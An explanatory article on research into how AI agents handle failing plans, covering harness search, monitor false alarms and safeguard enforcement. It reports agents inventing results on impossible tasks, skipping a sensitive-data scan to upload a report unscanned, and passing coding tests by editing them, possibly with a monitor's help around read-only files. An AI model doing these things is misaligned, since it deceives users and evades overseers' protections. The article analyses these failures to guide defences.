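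*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do after they recognise an obstacle. One task is to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. On 64 impossible tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle 84.4% of the time but handled it correctly only 40.6% of the time. The handling counted as correct only if GPT-5.5 itself abandoned the task, for the right reason and without inventing a result.

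The researchers left the model unchanged and searched for a better harness. In each of eight rounds, GPT-5.5 proposed three edits to the prompts, control flow or stopping rules, and the search kept the best harness so far. One search scored harnesses only on impossible tasks, and raised correct handling from 45.3% to 93.8% on the command-line tasks used for selection. A second search also counted completion of possible tasks, and improved results on both kinds.

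The two searches produced different results on new tasks in a simulated shop. The harness selected only for abandoning impossible tasks still handled 25% of the impossible tasks correctly, while its success on possible tasks fell from 59% to 28%. The harness selected on both kinds handled 31% of the impossible tasks correctly and completed 59% of the possible ones. With 32 tasks of each kind and one run per task, the difference between 25% and 31% is only two tasks, but the fall to 28% is hard to attribute to chance.

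No harness handled any of the 11 new shop tasks in which the obstacle appeared only after work had begun. Those tasks most closely resemble the case of an agent that concludes at hour six that approach A has failed.

A harness can also stop the work by itself. In one test, Chen and colleagues had the harness write the notice of abandonment, and it did so correctly on 83% of the impossible command-line tasks. They gave the agent no credit because it had written none of the notices. A user who only wants the work to stop may not care who wrote them, but the result doesn't show whether the agent acts on its own conclusions.

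### The cost of giving up too soon

A system that makes an agent quicker to abandon failed plans will usually make it abandon some sound ones too. Suppose approach A fails in a quarter of runs, and that without help the agent notices at hour six and switches to B. A monitor that catches the failure at hour two saves four hours, worth 12 points. Suppose the monitor also raises a false alarm in a fraction f of the runs where A is sound, and the agent obeys and loses 40 points, as in the earlier example of an unreliable check. The monitor's average effect is

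0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 40f = 3 − 30f.

A false-alarm rate of 10% per run cancels the entire gain. If a monitor makes 20 independent checks per run, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per check is enough to do this.

The result changes if the agent would never have dropped A on its own. Catching the failure at hour two is then worth 52 points (12 for the hours saved and 40 for the switch), and the monitor is worth having until false alarms reach 43%. Developers therefore need to know how often an agent gets unstuck without help before they add a monitor. In Sentry's paired runs, the agent got unstuck without help about a third of the time.

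Real monitors raise many false alarms. The judge rejected 38% of ToolPulse's fixation messages, and the true share of false alarms may be higher, because a human expert who reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on several kinds of trigger rejected 12 alarms that the judge had accepted. If 38% of the alarms in the example were false and the agent obeyed them all, the monitor would reduce the agent's score by about 3 points per run. ToolPulse's messages probably did less damage because the agent could ignore them.

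Advice can also do harm. In one run from the pilot study, the agent was missing a testing program. Without messages it installed the program, but with them it tried writing other code first and installed the program only after more failures. When Ji and colleagues removed Sentry's check on whether the agent needed help, the agent's average score on a shopping benchmark fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 it scored with no help. Keeping all the recovery lessons permanently in the agent's context also lowered scores. In one case, an agent with such lessons from another system found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

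An agent that abandons a plan can also lose a safeguard the plan contained. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. If the scanner stops working, the agent may look for another way to finish the task and upload the report unscanned. This counts as a successful recovery if success is measured only by whether the report was uploaded.

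Ma and colleagues tested seven models on tasks with safeguards of this kind. When the fault affected a protective step, the agent continued without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when faults occurred at random. In 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, the agent still completed the task, so a test that measured only completion would have counted them as successes.

The proposed solution keeps the list of safeguards separate from the plan. The agent can change its plan freely, but immediately before each sensitive action, software checks that the required protections are in place. In a further experiment, all 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without this enforcement. Some agents had continued to plan unprotected actions after reading that a check had failed, so telling them was not enough.

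### When the agent's own goal is going well

These remedies mostly give an agent better information about whether its plan is working, or more chances to use that information. They help when the plan fails to achieve the agent's own goal. If a coding agent's only goal is to pass the tests, and it passes them by editing them, its plan has achieved that goal. Its history is accurate and it isn't stuck, so a monitor that looks for repetition won't detect a problem. A note saying that the user wanted working software may give it no new information.

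A recovery system could make matters worse. If the agent's first attempt to edit the tests fails because the files are read-only, a monitor that detects only that the task has stalled may help the agent find another way to change them.

Selecting a harness and blocking actions can still work, because the developer sets the standard for which harness to keep and which actions to allow. Neither method gives the agent its own reason to stop. If the developer scores harnesses by whether the tests pass, the search may well select one that makes the agent better at editing the tests.
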